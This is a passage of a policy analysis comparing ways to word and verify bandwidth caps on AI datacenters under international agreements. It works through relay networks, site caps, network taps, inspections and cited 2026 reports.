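The wording of a cap determines which of these routes it covers. A rule-maker can compare wordings by applying each to the same two networks. In the first, nine relays connect sites A and B, with 100 Tbit/s on every link. The second is the full mesh of 23 sites that trains Epoch AI's model, with 0.52 Pbit/s on every link and 11.5 Pbit/s at every site.

The test uses a limit of 100 Tbit/s for the network with relays and 1 Pbit/s for the mesh. A wording passes if it keeps A and B from exchanging more than 100 Tbit/s and makes the mesh illegal. The test does not cover whether those limits are low enough to discourage pooling, which depends on the training method.

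| What the rule counts | Highest legal rate from A to B | The 23-site mesh | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each link | Unlimited, with more cables | Legal | Almost none |
| Each pair of sites | 1,000 Tbit/s | Legal | Almost none |
| Data by origin and final destination | 100 Tbit/s if relays only forward data, 1,000 if they add up gradients | Legal | Some loss of privacy |
| Sites joined by any chain of fast links | 1,000 Tbit/s | Legal | None at a high threshold, large at a low one |
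| Each site's total | 100 Tbit/s | Illegal | Customers' traffic uses up part of the limit |
| The total leaving any group of sites | 100 Tbit/s | Illegal | Possibly severe, because many sites may share one limit |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include some restriction on bandwidth or delay. It treats these restrictions as one type of policy, although a restriction's effect depends heavily on what it counts.

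### One link or one pair at a time

A per-link limit sets a maximum speed for each link. Export controls work this way. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), which member countries use to coordinate their export controls, sets a per-link speed threshold for equipment that combines the power of several computers (item 4.A.3.g). A per-link threshold makes sense for goods because an official has to decide whether a particular piece of equipment may leave the country.

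A cap on each link does not limit the total bandwidth between two sites. Sites A and B don't need relays, since they can lay ten cables of 100 Tbit/s each. The owner of Epoch AI's ring could replace every 6 Pbit/s connection with six of 1 Pbit/s. If the rule treats each fiber pair as a link, Internet2's 57.6 Tbit/s per pair is already legal, and the owner can use as many pairs as the trench will hold.

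A pair cap allows both test networks. The owner could also replace the nine relays with a single network building that has no AI chips and 900 Tbit/s to each of A and B, which would carry the same traffic without falling under the cap.

A rule-maker could try to fix the pair cap by dividing it by the number of other sites. For 23 sites, 1 Pbit/s divided by 22 is about 45 Tbit/s per pair, less than a tenth of what each mesh link needs (own arithmetic). Each site's links to other AI sites could then total at most 1 Pbit/s, as under a site cap, but the owner could not shift capacity from a quiet link to a busy one. Every new site would also force the existing ones to slow their links, and traffic through exchanges and carriers would still not count toward the limit.

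### Counting data by origin and final destination

The telephone regulations suggest adding up all data that starts at A and ends at B, whatever route it takes. This works if the nine relays only forward data. All ten streams then start at A and end at B, so the regulator counts 1,000 Tbit/s against a limit of 100.

The count fails if the relays add up gradients. Suppose A and B each divide their gradient into ten parts. Each of nine relays receives the same part from both sites, adds the two together and returns the sum to both. A and B exchange the last part directly. Every link carries a tenth of a gradient in each direction, as it did when the relays only forwarded data, so A and B finish just as quickly. But each relay is now the final destination of everything it receives and the origin of everything it sends. The regulator therefore counts 100 Tbit/s from A to each relay, 100 from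 each relay to B and 100 from A to B, each within the limit (own arithmetic).

The same is true of every site in the full mesh, so the count for any pair is 0.52 Pbit/s, about half the limit, even if the owner reports every transfer honestly.

A stricter definition could treat a sum as coming from every site that contributed to it. Each site in the mesh would then count as sending its whole gradient to every other site, at about 6 Pbit/s per pair, and the mesh would be illegal. But the figures would no longer match physical traffic. B would appear to receive over 130 Pbit/s from the other 22 sites, although its links bring in only 11.5 Pbit/s (own arithmetic). The regulator would also need to know what each site calculates from the data it receives. If C trains a model partly on results from A and later sends a copy to B, it is hard to say how much of that copy came from A.

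This wording doesn't affect customers' bandwidth but would reduce their privacy somewhat. To trace where data starts and ends, the regulator would need records from exchanges and carriers that also serve the public, and perhaps access to the contents of encrypted traffic.

### Counting connected sites as one

A rule can also treat sites with fast links between them as a single site, add up their chips and compare the total with the size limit. If A has a fast link to C, and C has one to B, all three count as one site. US Executive Order 14110 used the phrase "transitively connected" for machines joined through such a chain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order's reporting requirement applied to clusters with more than 100 Gbit/s of networking bandwidth and a capacity above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100 chips (own arithmetic).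 The requirement counted only machines in a single datacenter, so it never covered a group of sites. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, proposed a reporting rule with the same phrase. Another executive order revoked Order 14110 in January 2025.

A chain rule with a threshold of 1 Pbit/s counts the 23 sites in Epoch AI's ring as one site with 3.7 million chips, because every link in the ring is faster than the threshold. But if the owner connects the same sites as a full mesh, no link exceeds the threshold, and they count as 23 separate sites.

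The nine relays escape the rule for the same reason. None of their links exceeds 100 Tbit/s, and a rule applied to each link separately doesn't limit the total across parallel routes. Lowering the threshold helps only until the owner adds more relays. With 99 relays, the threshold would have to be 1 Tbit/s to keep traffic between A and B within 100 Tbit/s. Two sites with a single 2 Tbit/s link would then count as one, although they could exchange only a fiftieth of the intended limit (own arithmetic).

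The rule could instead count two sites as one whenever the maximum flow between them exceeds the limit. Maximum flow includes parallel routes, so this rule catches both test networks. It also groups sites consistently. If the maximum flows from A to B and from B to C both exceed the limit, so does the maximum flow from A to C, because any cut that separates A from C also separates A from B or B from C, and its capacity must therefore exceed the limit.

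The public internet is a problem for both versions. At the executive order's threshold of 100 Gbit/s, two sites with fast ports at the same exchange are part of one chain, and so are sites on different continents if their carriers connect to one another. Almost every large AI site in the world could therefore count as part of one cluster. The rule-maker could exclude public networks, but then owners could use them as relays.

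A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes further in adding up links. It is the source of the 16-chip limit in Rahman's scenarios. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the treaty's definition of a cluster in full. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if they have an "inter-node aggregate bandwidth" of more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The aggregate is the sum of the bandwidth between separate machines, so dividing traffic among many slow links doesn't avoid the 25 Gbit/s threshold.

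MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacenter. A small enough network can still stay below it. In Rahman's cheapest arrangement at 100 Mbit/s, the connections of all 34 nodes add up to only 3.4 Gbit/s (own arithmetic). The clause on working together covers these nodes, but MIRI points out that an owner caught with one could deny that it belonged to a network. In April 2026, MIRI therefore also required registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. It estimates that this requirement nearly doubles an evader's costs, compared with an increase of about half in Rahman's paper.

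For large sites, the clause on working together is more useful. It applies at any speed, so it covers low-communication training, and the regulator already knows where the sites are and who owns them. An American export rule of November 2026 takes a similar approach. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says the rule is meant to stop companies from using datacenters in third countries to get around existing chip controls.

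The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to foreign datacenters that give a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule sets a threshold for computing power but doesn't cap bandwidth. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the threshold equals about 758 H100s, either at one datacenter or across "linked data centers", including those linked only digitally.

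Law firms summarize the definition of linked datacenters differently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses *or* instead of *and*. If a rule required all three, an owner whose sites shared a training run could argue that the sites didn't balance workloads and so weren't linked. A rule-maker who borrows this definition should count datacenters as linked if they do any one of the three.

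Under such a definition, A and B count as one site because they train one model, and relays without AI chips add nothing to the total. The mesh counts as one site with 3.7 million chips. The definition works for both test networks if the regulator can prove that the sites train together. A bandwidth cap is a useful addition because a regulator can enforce it without knowing what the chips are doing.

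### Each site's total

A site cap covers all of a site's outside links together, so it keeps A and B within 100 Tbit/s, whether the relays forward data or add it up. The regulator doesn't need authority over exchanges, carriers or other relays.

The mesh would violate a site cap of 1 Pbit/s because each site uses 11.5 Pbit/s. The owner could comply by reducing each link to about 45 Tbit/s, and synchronization would then take 2.2 seconds instead of 0.19 (own arithmetic). That is still less than half a training step, so this cap would hardly slow the run. The cap is too high, but it does limit the owner to the bandwidth it states, so the regulator can lower the number without rewriting the rule.

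American export controls once used a similar total for individual chips. The October 2022 rule covered a chip if its computing speed and its total transfer rate over all inputs and outputs were both high enough. In China, NVIDIA then sold the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing speed but slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the transfer rate condition.

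Total bandwidth was a poor test in the chip controls because a chip could escape them by failing to meet just one of the two conditions. By contrast, an owner who slows a site's connections is doing what a site cap requires. The change to the chip controls is still a warning to rule-makers because it implies that BIS no longer considered slow connections enough to make a fast chip harmless. Low-communication training also raises doubt about whether slow connections make a whole site harmless.

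### What customers would lose

The main drawback of a site cap is that it also limits traffic with customers. For text, this hardly matters. A site with 100,000 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second at 2 bytes per token, would carry 16 Gbit/s of text. That is about 30 times what Scher and Thiergart's estimate implies for a site of this size, but less than 2% of a 1 Tbit/s site cap (own arithmetic).

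Images, video and large files need much more. The table uses deliberately simple assumptions for the same site (own arithmetic).

| Traffic | Assumption | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10,000 tokens per second per chip, 2 bytes each | 16 Gbit/s |
| Images | One 1-megabyte image per second per chip | 800 Gbit/s |
| Video | One 5 Mbit/s stream per chip | 500 Gbit/s |
| Dataset | 1 petabyte delivered in a day | 93 Gbit/s |
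| Model file | Epoch AI's model delivered in an hour | 320 Gbit/s |

Suppose a third of the chips produce text, a third images and a third video, while a dataset and a new model arrive. The site then sends about 440 Gbit/s and receives about 410 Gbit/s (own arithmetic). A site cap of 1 Tbit/s in each direction leaves room for this traffic and for a backup set of cables. A cap of 100 Gbit/s would still allow all the text, but the site would have to give up most of its images and video.

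Customers would therefore lose little under a cap that stops lockstep training of Epoch AI's model, for which two sites need 230 Tbit/s. Low-communication training is harder to separate from ordinary use because a model file is as large as a gradient. A connection that can deliver Epoch AI's model in 42 minutes can also carry an update every 500 steps. Delivering the model over a whole day would need only 13 Gbit/s (own arithmetic), but that is still above the 5 to 10 Gbit/s below which the most economical method in the earlier comparison stops being worthwhile.

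If the cap covers a whole campus, ordinary cloud services there would use up part of it. A rule-maker can avoid this by drawing the boundary around only the buildings with AI chips, but traffic between those buildings and the storage and ordinary servers next door would then count toward the cap. Those links may be some of the busiest on the campus.

### Why the rule can't simply leave customers out

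A rule-maker might prefer to limit only a site's aggregate reachable bandwidth, the total rate at which it can exchange data with other AI sites, and leave customers' traffic unrestricted. On an open internet, this is nearly the same as limiting all of the site's external traffic.

Suppose site A has 200 Gbit/s of private links to other AI sites and an 800 Gbit/s internet connection for its customers. A can also use that connection to reach the other AI sites, since they have internet connections too. If those sites can together receive at least 800 Gbit/s over the internet, and the networks in between can carry it, A's aggregate reachable bandwidth is 1 Tbit/s, equal to the total capacity of its links (own arithmetic).

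The figure falls below the site total only if the bottleneck is outside A's boundary. This is unlikely at 800 Gbit/s, since the Frankfurt exchange alone carries many times as much. It is more plausible for an internet connection of several hundred terabits per second, but a regulator would have trouble proving that none of the networks outside could carry the traffic.

To exempt customers' traffic, the regulator would have to make sure that this traffic can't reach other AI sites. An independent company could run a gateway that accepts only requests from registered customers and returns only the answers. If the gateway blocked all other traffic, A's aggregate reachable bandwidth would fall to the 200 Gbit/s of its private links. A customer could still forward data to another AI site, so the gateway would also need a limit for each customer.

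An exemption based on what the traffic is for would be weaker still. BIS's November 2026 rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the ones that choose posts on social media. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, warns that the exemption could become a major loophole if BIS interprets it broadly, partly because BIS also has to verify how companies use the chips. A bandwidth exemption for "customer traffic" would have the same problem.

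The owner could also put the chips that serve customers in separate buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider a similar separation under the BIS rule, keeping computing power for companies that the rule covers apart from computing power for everyone else. A bandwidth cap could then set a very low limit for training buildings and a higher one for buildings that serve customers. However, chips that serve customers can usually train models too, so the regulator would have to check that the buildings with the higher limit weren't used for training.

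### Dividing one site into several

If every site has the same cap, an owner may try to get more bandwidth by registering each building on a campus as a separate site. This doesn't help if every building holds a full copy of the model, because each building then has to send and receive a whole gradient over its own capped links and has fewer chips for training.

Dividing a campus does reduce the bandwidth each building needs if the buildings hold different parts of the model. Suppose each of Epoch AI's 23 campuses consists of ten buildings, and each building holds a tenth of the model's layers. A building then exchanges only a tenth of the gradient with its counterparts on the other campuses. For every token, it also passes intermediate results to the next building and receives results back from it during the gradient calculation. If the results passed each way contain 50,000 numbers per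 token, at 2 bytes each, a building needs about 59 Tbit/s in each direction, compared with about 440 Tbit/s for an undivided campus (own arithmetic).

Under a site cap of 100 Tbit/s, the undivided campuses would need 22 seconds for each exchange and run at less than a quarter of full speed, while the divided ones could run at full speed.

The most direct remedy is to set the cap in proportion to the number of chips. If a campus of 160,000 chips may have 100 Tbit/s, a building with 16,000 may have 10 Tbit/s. The divided campuses would then take about 30 seconds per exchange, longer than if the owner had not divided them (own arithmetic). A proportional cap also suits customers, because text, image and video traffic grows with the number of chips. Small sites would wait longer for large model files, so the rule might need a minimum allowance, set low enough that owners couldn't gain by creating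 many tiny sites.

The rule-maker could also count nearby buildings under common control as one site. Distance alone is not enough, as the two pairs of neighboring power plants in Epoch AI's design show. Some neighbors belong to unrelated companies, and an owner could place parts of one campus just beyond any fixed distance. An owner could also get around a test based only on ownership by transferring buildings to subsidiaries.

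The BIS rule shows how to deal with subsidiaries. It is based on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. According to the National Law Review, it also calls for checks of direct and indirect ownership or control so that companies can't avoid it through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a datacenter won't provide enough information about its customers, the chip seller must presume a violation unless it can resolve the doubt. A bandwidth rule could similarly treat neighboring buildings as one site until their owners show that they are independent.

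National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the export rule covers access through intermediaries and changes of use after the chips are installed. A bandwidth rule needs both provisions, because two independent sites can come under one owner years after they open, and a company can control a building's computing power through a lease. Both depend on enforcement, and ChinaTalk reports that chips and computing power already reach Chinese firms through seemingly harmless intermediaries.

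An owner is unlikely to hide a large campus just by dividing it. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably find datacenters above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's sites use 300 to 800 megawatts each, so the owner would have to divide each into at least 30 to 80 parts to get below 10 megawatts (own arithmetic).

### The total leaving any group of sites

Another remedy for division is to limit the total bandwidth between any group of AI sites and everything outside the group. A single site also counts as a group, so this rule is at least as strict as a site cap. It also makes both test networks illegal. With a limit of 100 Tbit/s, the ten buildings of a divided campus would share that bandwidth for all outside traffic. Exchanging gradients with the other campuses would take 22 seconds, the same as for an undivided campus (own arithmetic).

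Taken literally, the wording would be far too strict. All AI sites in a country also form a group, so they would have to share a 1 Tbit/s limit for all traffic with their customers. With 1,000 sites, each would get 1 Gbit/s on average (own arithmetic).

A limit proportional to the group's chips would avoid this, but it would add nothing to a site cap with the same proportion. The traffic leaving a group can't exceed the sum of what its members may send and receive, so if every site complies, every group does too. A group limit is more useful if it covers only sites under common control that together have no more chips than one site may have. Ten small buildings would then share the allowance of one full-sized site, while an owner with 23 full-sized sites would have a separate allowance for each.

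Checking every group is also laborious. A computer can go through the 8 million or so groups that 23 sites can form, but 60 sites can form over a billion billion (own arithmetic). The rule depends on the largest cut in the network, and no known method finds that quickly in every network, although a regulator can quickly find the smallest cut even in a large one.

To enforce a site cap, the regulator only has to check each site's boundary, where inspectors can find the cables. A draft could limit the total capacity of links crossing that boundary, in each direction, to a set amount per 1,000 AI chips, with a maximum for any site. Nearby buildings under common control would count as one site, and the limit would apply whatever the traffic is for and wherever it is going.

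## Checking whether sites are relaying

A verifier, meaning a regulator or a team of inspectors from another country, can check for relaying in five steps:

1. List every connection between a site and the outside.
2. Measure the total at the site's boundary.
3. Compare the total with what the owner says the site is used for.
4. Look for places where about as much data leaves as arrives but little computing takes place.
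5. Inspect the suspicious sites.

The list and the measurement are enough to check a site cap. The other steps are meant to find relays and pooled training, which matter most under a pair cap or a limit based on origin and destination.

### Listing the connections and measuring the total

The list has to include every cable, radio link and satellite dish that can carry data across the boundary, along with its top speed and the first place it leads to. Cankaya (2026) explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that this is manageable because all the traffic has to leave the building on a few fibers before it reaches the very complicated networks between a datacenter and its users.

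The list should include unused fibers because the owner could connect equipment to them later. Inspectors could seal them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the agency's tamper-evident seals as the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail.

Missing a cable is the worst error at this stage because it makes every later figure too low. Signals that escape without a cable are too slow to matter much. The fastest method Cankaya found picks up radio emissions from a computer's memory and carries about 1,000 bits per second over three meters. Sending one update of Epoch AI's model that way would take about 9,000 years, even at 4 bits per entry (own arithmetic).

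If the cap limits capacity, the verifier adds up the top speeds on the list and needs to recheck only when the equipment changes. If it limits actual traffic, counters at the boundary must run continuously, and the verifier needs some assurance that the owner hasn't altered the readings.

### A prototype from July 2026

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built and tested a small system that measures traffic between machines in a datacenter rather than at a site's boundary. MIRI's Aaron Scher supervised the work. The test used two machines in Microsoft's cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, connected by a 100 Gbit/s link. A program on each machine recorded how much data that machine sent and received, and a server stored the readings and raised alerts.

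| Workload | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|
| Training in lockstep, two language models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images, one request every two seconds | Bursts of up to 700 kB/s |

One graph shows a lower figure for training, about 1 GB/s averaged over five minutes. Video generation stayed below 1 MB/s and had longer pauses between bursts than image generation. DiLoCo cut the total data exchanged in a run from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still at least 150 times the alert threshold of 1 MB/s.

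The program took a reading every 15 seconds, so it could miss a short burst. A second alert therefore went off if more than 2 GB passed between the nodes in an hour. One full update of the 8-billion-parameter model in the DiLoCo test is 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, eight times the alert's limit (own arithmetic).

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that 1 MB/s could also be a hard limit, which wouldn't depend on how often the program takes readings. The 16 GB update would then take 4.4 hours. But loading the 70-billion-parameter model from the text test would take about 39 hours (own arithmetic), so the rule would need an exception. They propose allowing rare bursts, or first sending the model to a server the verifier trusts, which would check it before passing it on.

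The threshold suits only the cluster they tested. They estimate that a node with 72 chips serving a large language model would need about 1.4 MB/s, which exceeds the threshold. It also can't be scaled up to a whole site, because allowing 1 MB/s for every two chips would give a site with 100,000 chips 400 Gbit/s. That is more than three times what two sites need to train Epoch AI's model with 500 local steps and 4 bits per entry (own arithmetic).

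Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the software "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the owner's machines, where the owner controls both the measurements and the reports. It monitors only each node's main network card and the connections between the node's chips. A complete version would have to cover every network card and the separate networks staff use to manage the machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave open whether bandwidth limits like these would stop reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of generating text, or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters.

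The prototype's written procedure has the same weakness as a pair cap. The verifier is supposed to check that traffic stays below the threshold "across all node pairs", but the counters record each node's total. The pair traffic and the node total are the same when there are only two nodes, but with 1,000 nodes, each has 999 partners, so a limit of 1 MB/s per pair permits about 1 GB/s per node (own arithmetic). That equals the five-minute average for lockstep training and is at least five times the DiLoCo bursts.

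A full mesh of those 1,000 nodes could add up a 16 GB gradient in about 32 seconds, while two nodes alone would need 4.4 hours (own arithmetic). The procedure should apply the threshold to each node's total, which the program already records.

### Limiters and taps

Separate hardware can make the measurements harder to falsify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 Amodo, an engineering company, built a prototype bandwidth limiter for trays of chips using data processing units, which are programmable network cards. For a whole site, the simplest way to limit bandwidth may be to restrict the number of ports. A site with two 400 Gbit/s ports and no other connection can't exceed 800 Gbit/s in each direction, whatever software it runs.

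A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it, often by splitting off some of the light in a fiber. In Cankaya's design, the tap gives the verifier only a time and a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that doesn't reveal its content. The owner keeps the data and, if the verifier later has questions about a transfer, submits it to a secure facility, which checks whether it matches the hash and complies with the rules.

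Cankaya estimates that 200,000 chips answering text requests would produce about 600 Gbit/s of outside traffic. The materials for taps that could handle 100 times that traffic would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 datacenter. This excludes the guards, cameras and seals needed to make sure no cable bypasses the taps.

Tests in Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* suggest that the equipment would take up more space than Cankaya's estimate implies. One server with a 32-core processor could fingerprint 400 Gbit/s of traffic in packets of at least 1,500 bytes, but it fell behind with much smaller packets. A data processing unit managed only about 162 Gbit/s. At one server per 400 Gbit/s link, a site limited to 1.2 Tbit/s would need three servers, while Meta's lowest figure for the connection between two regions, 16 Pbit/s, would require 40,000 (own arithmetic).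 Cankaya proposes specialized chips instead, which Amodo hasn't tested yet. A verifier who only wants to check a bandwidth cap can count the data without fingerprinting it.

Neither side will want to rely on a device that only the other controls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for the boundary that addresses this problem. The owner can see and recalculate every fingerprint the verifier receives, but can't change it. The gateway also standardizes the timing and labels of packets so that they can't carry hidden messages. The design assumes that someone else guards the building and searches for undeclared datacenters.

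In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe taps inside a datacenter that would record random samples of traffic between racks, servers or even individual chips. These could help show whether the chips are doing what the owner declared, but the strongest version would require new hardware next to the chips, and the world might need millions of taps. A bandwidth cap needs taps only at the datacenter's boundary, where there are far fewer links. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that governments could verify rules about computing in datacenters within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes combines special-purpose devices in datacenters with a separate facility, checked by both sides, that analyzes confidential data.

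Encryption hides the content of traffic but not its volume, timing or direction, or the addresses that networks need to deliver it, so it doesn't stop a verifier from measuring a site's total traffic. To check content, a verifier needs either unencrypted data or the keys. Cankaya writes that traffic at a datacenter's boundary is often unencrypted, because the provider decrypts customers' requests elsewhere. But Cankaya and colleagues say that it usually arrives encrypted, and suggest placing the gateway just behind the point where the datacenter decrypts it. In either case, the owner can usually save the keys and hand them over later, unless they are held in a protected area inside a chip that hides them even from the datacenter's operator.

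### Comparing the total with declared use

For this step, the verifier needs to know which services a site provides and roughly how many requests it handles. Cankaya's calculation shows how large ordinary traffic can be. A group of 256 chips produces about 385,000 tokens per second. The service sends each token in its own message of about 250 bytes, although the token itself needs only two. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips sends about 300 Gbit/s, of which only 2.4 Gbit/s is tokens (own arithmetic).

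An allowance of 300 Gbit/s for text would leave room for the 115 Gbit/s that two sites need for low-communication training. The verifier can reduce this problem by checking each direction separately. In Cankaya's example, users' requests contain only about 2% as much data as the answers, or 5.6 Gbit/s for the whole site. Two sites that train together exchange about the same amount in each direction, so incoming traffic would be about 20 times what the declared service would receive (own arithmetic). The owner could also send tokens in a compact form to a gateway elsewhere that adds the packaging, which would let the verifier set a much lower allowance.

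Other services make the comparison less reliable. Cankaya found that a fast image model produces about 300 times as much output per chip-hour as a language model, not counting the packaging around each token. Customers uploading videos or an owner moving a dataset can also sharply raise incoming traffic. So some unexplained traffic will come from a new product or a bad forecast. Owners may also try to disguise training traffic as ordinary traffic, which can defeat this comparison, but the disguised traffic still counts toward the site's cap.

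Rahman's low rating of traffic monitoring applies to internet providers searching for small hidden sites among millions of customers, not to a verifier who already has a list of large sites.

### Looking for places that pass data on

A relay that only forwards data sends out as much as it receives. The verifier can add up the traffic in each direction over several minutes and compare the totals with the amount of computing at the same site. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much the chips are working. The table shows what each combination of traffic and computing suggests, and what else might explain it.

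| Traffic | Computing | Likely explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| About equal in and out | Little | A relay, or a building that adds up gradients | An exchange, a carrier's hub or part of a content network |
| About equal in and out | A lot | Training together with other sites | Editing or translating video for customers |
| Mostly out | A lot | Answering customers | Sending out a new model |
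| Mostly in | Any amount | Receiving a dataset or model | Storing backups |

Buildings that add up gradients, like the six network buildings in the earlier example, return as much data as they receive, so their traffic shows the same pattern as a relay's.

Internet exchanges cause the most obvious false alarms. Content networks, which store copies of popular files near users, can also cause them. They usually send much more traffic than they receive because they send out each stored file many times, but they also pass on files they haven't stored, which can look like relaying. Cankaya mentions such networks with connections to more than 13,000 other networks and a combined capacity of over 405 Tbit/s.

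The verifier needs records for each customer's port, rather than for the whole building, to tell a relay from an exchange. In an exchange, each network sends traffic to many others, while a relay between A and B sends nearly all of A's traffic to B and B's to A. But a relay can be a small part of a real exchange. Two sites that exchange 460 Gbit/s in each direction would account for about 5% of the Frankfurt exchange's peak, so the building's total would not reveal them. The exchange has 1,002 members and therefore 501,501 pairs of networks to compare (own arithmetic), although the verifier could start with the networks that serve AI sites.

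Looking for sites that do little computing also misses sites that add up one another's gradients while they train, as in the mesh of 23 sites. These sites send about as much data as they receive, so the verifier should investigate that pattern even where the chips are busy. Splitting traffic among many relays makes each one harder to notice but doesn't affect the measurement at A and B.

Even a low rate of false alarms could keep inspectors busy. If a verifier checked 1,000 network buildings each month and wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would have 20 false alarms to investigate (own arithmetic). Readers commenting on *A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute* (2026), a draft plan for verifying how AI chips are used, noted that after enough false alarms, a verifier may start to ignore real ones. The draft recommends testing the system for typical errors before using it, and agreeing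 in advance on how an investigation proceeds until it finds either a fault or deliberate cheating.

### Inspecting a site

Inspectors can follow each cable from the boundary to the equipment, check its top speed, count the ports and make sure that the seals are intact. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites as a precedent a nuclear arms treaty that allowed a limited number of highly structured visits to count specific hardware, such as the warheads on a deployed missile. Counting fibers and ports is similar and doesn't require inspectors to look at the owner's models or customer data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner's staff accompany inspectors, as is normal in nuclear arms control. They also suggest that the verifier may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

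An inspection shows how the site is connected on that day, so it works best together with seals and continuous measurement. The draft on low-trust verification argues that random checks are effective because a cheater has to evade every one to stay hidden. But the chance of detection depends on how long the cheating lasts. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding an illegal relay, they have a 72% chance of finding one that operates for a year, but only a 27% chance of finding one that operates for three months (own arithmetic), which is about how long Epoch AI's 100-day training run would take.

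Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Someone has to order the fiber for a relay and set up its routes, so staff at the site or a carrier may know about it even if the traffic looks normal.

### Relays outside the agreement

The wording of a cap determines how many of these steps the verifier needs and who has to cooperate.

| What the cap limits | What the verifier has to establish | Whose records are needed | If a relay is outside the agreement |
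|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair of sites | Where each direct link ends | Both sites, and any carrier between them | The relayed traffic doesn't count |
| Data by origin and final destination | Where each transfer really begins and ends | Sites, carriers, exchanges and relays | The verifier may lose track of the data |
| The maximum flow between sites | The capacity of the whole network | Everyone who operates part of it | The calculated flow may be too low |
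| Each site's total | The total at each boundary | Only the site | The data still counts at A and B |

With 23 sites, a verifier needs 23 totals to check a site cap but has to check 253 pairs for a pair cap (own arithmetic). The pair cap is even harder to check when a site's link runs to a carrier's building, because the verifier has to find out from the carrier where the data goes next. The verifier has the same problem when examining a relay.

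Suppose A and B are in countries that have joined an agreement, and a network building in a country that hasn't joined relays data between them. That country has no obligation to share the building's records or admit inspectors. Satellite images and intelligence may show that the building exists, but Harack and colleagues write that these methods don't reliably reveal what another country's computers are doing. Under a site cap, the verifier doesn't need to know what the building's computers are doing.

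Fingerprints could recover some of the missing information. A commenter on the low-trust draft asked whether sites could train together if every fingerprint of data leaving one monitored site had to match data arriving at another. If taps at A and B record the same fingerprints, the verifier knows that data went from one to the other, even if it passed through a relay abroad. The fingerprints won't match if the relay encrypts the data again or adds it to another gradient. Traffic with customers won't match either, so a missing match isn't evidence of cheating.

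The draft's author replied that links between sites would be hard to secure, and suggested sampling them at random so that the owner can't predict which link the verifier will check. The author also expected very large datacenters to make training across several sites unnecessary. But developers already pool sites, and a limit on site size would give them another reason to do so.

A site cap still can't control sites that the agreement doesn't cover. It limits how much data A can exchange with a datacenter abroad, but two datacenters in countries outside the agreement can be connected at any speed, and so can undeclared sites at home. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many places will work with little loss, and conclude that verification has to include small datacenters as well as large ones. To find hidden sites, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking the location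 and owner of random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction. This wouldn't find a relay that has no AI chips, but it could reveal the sites at either end.
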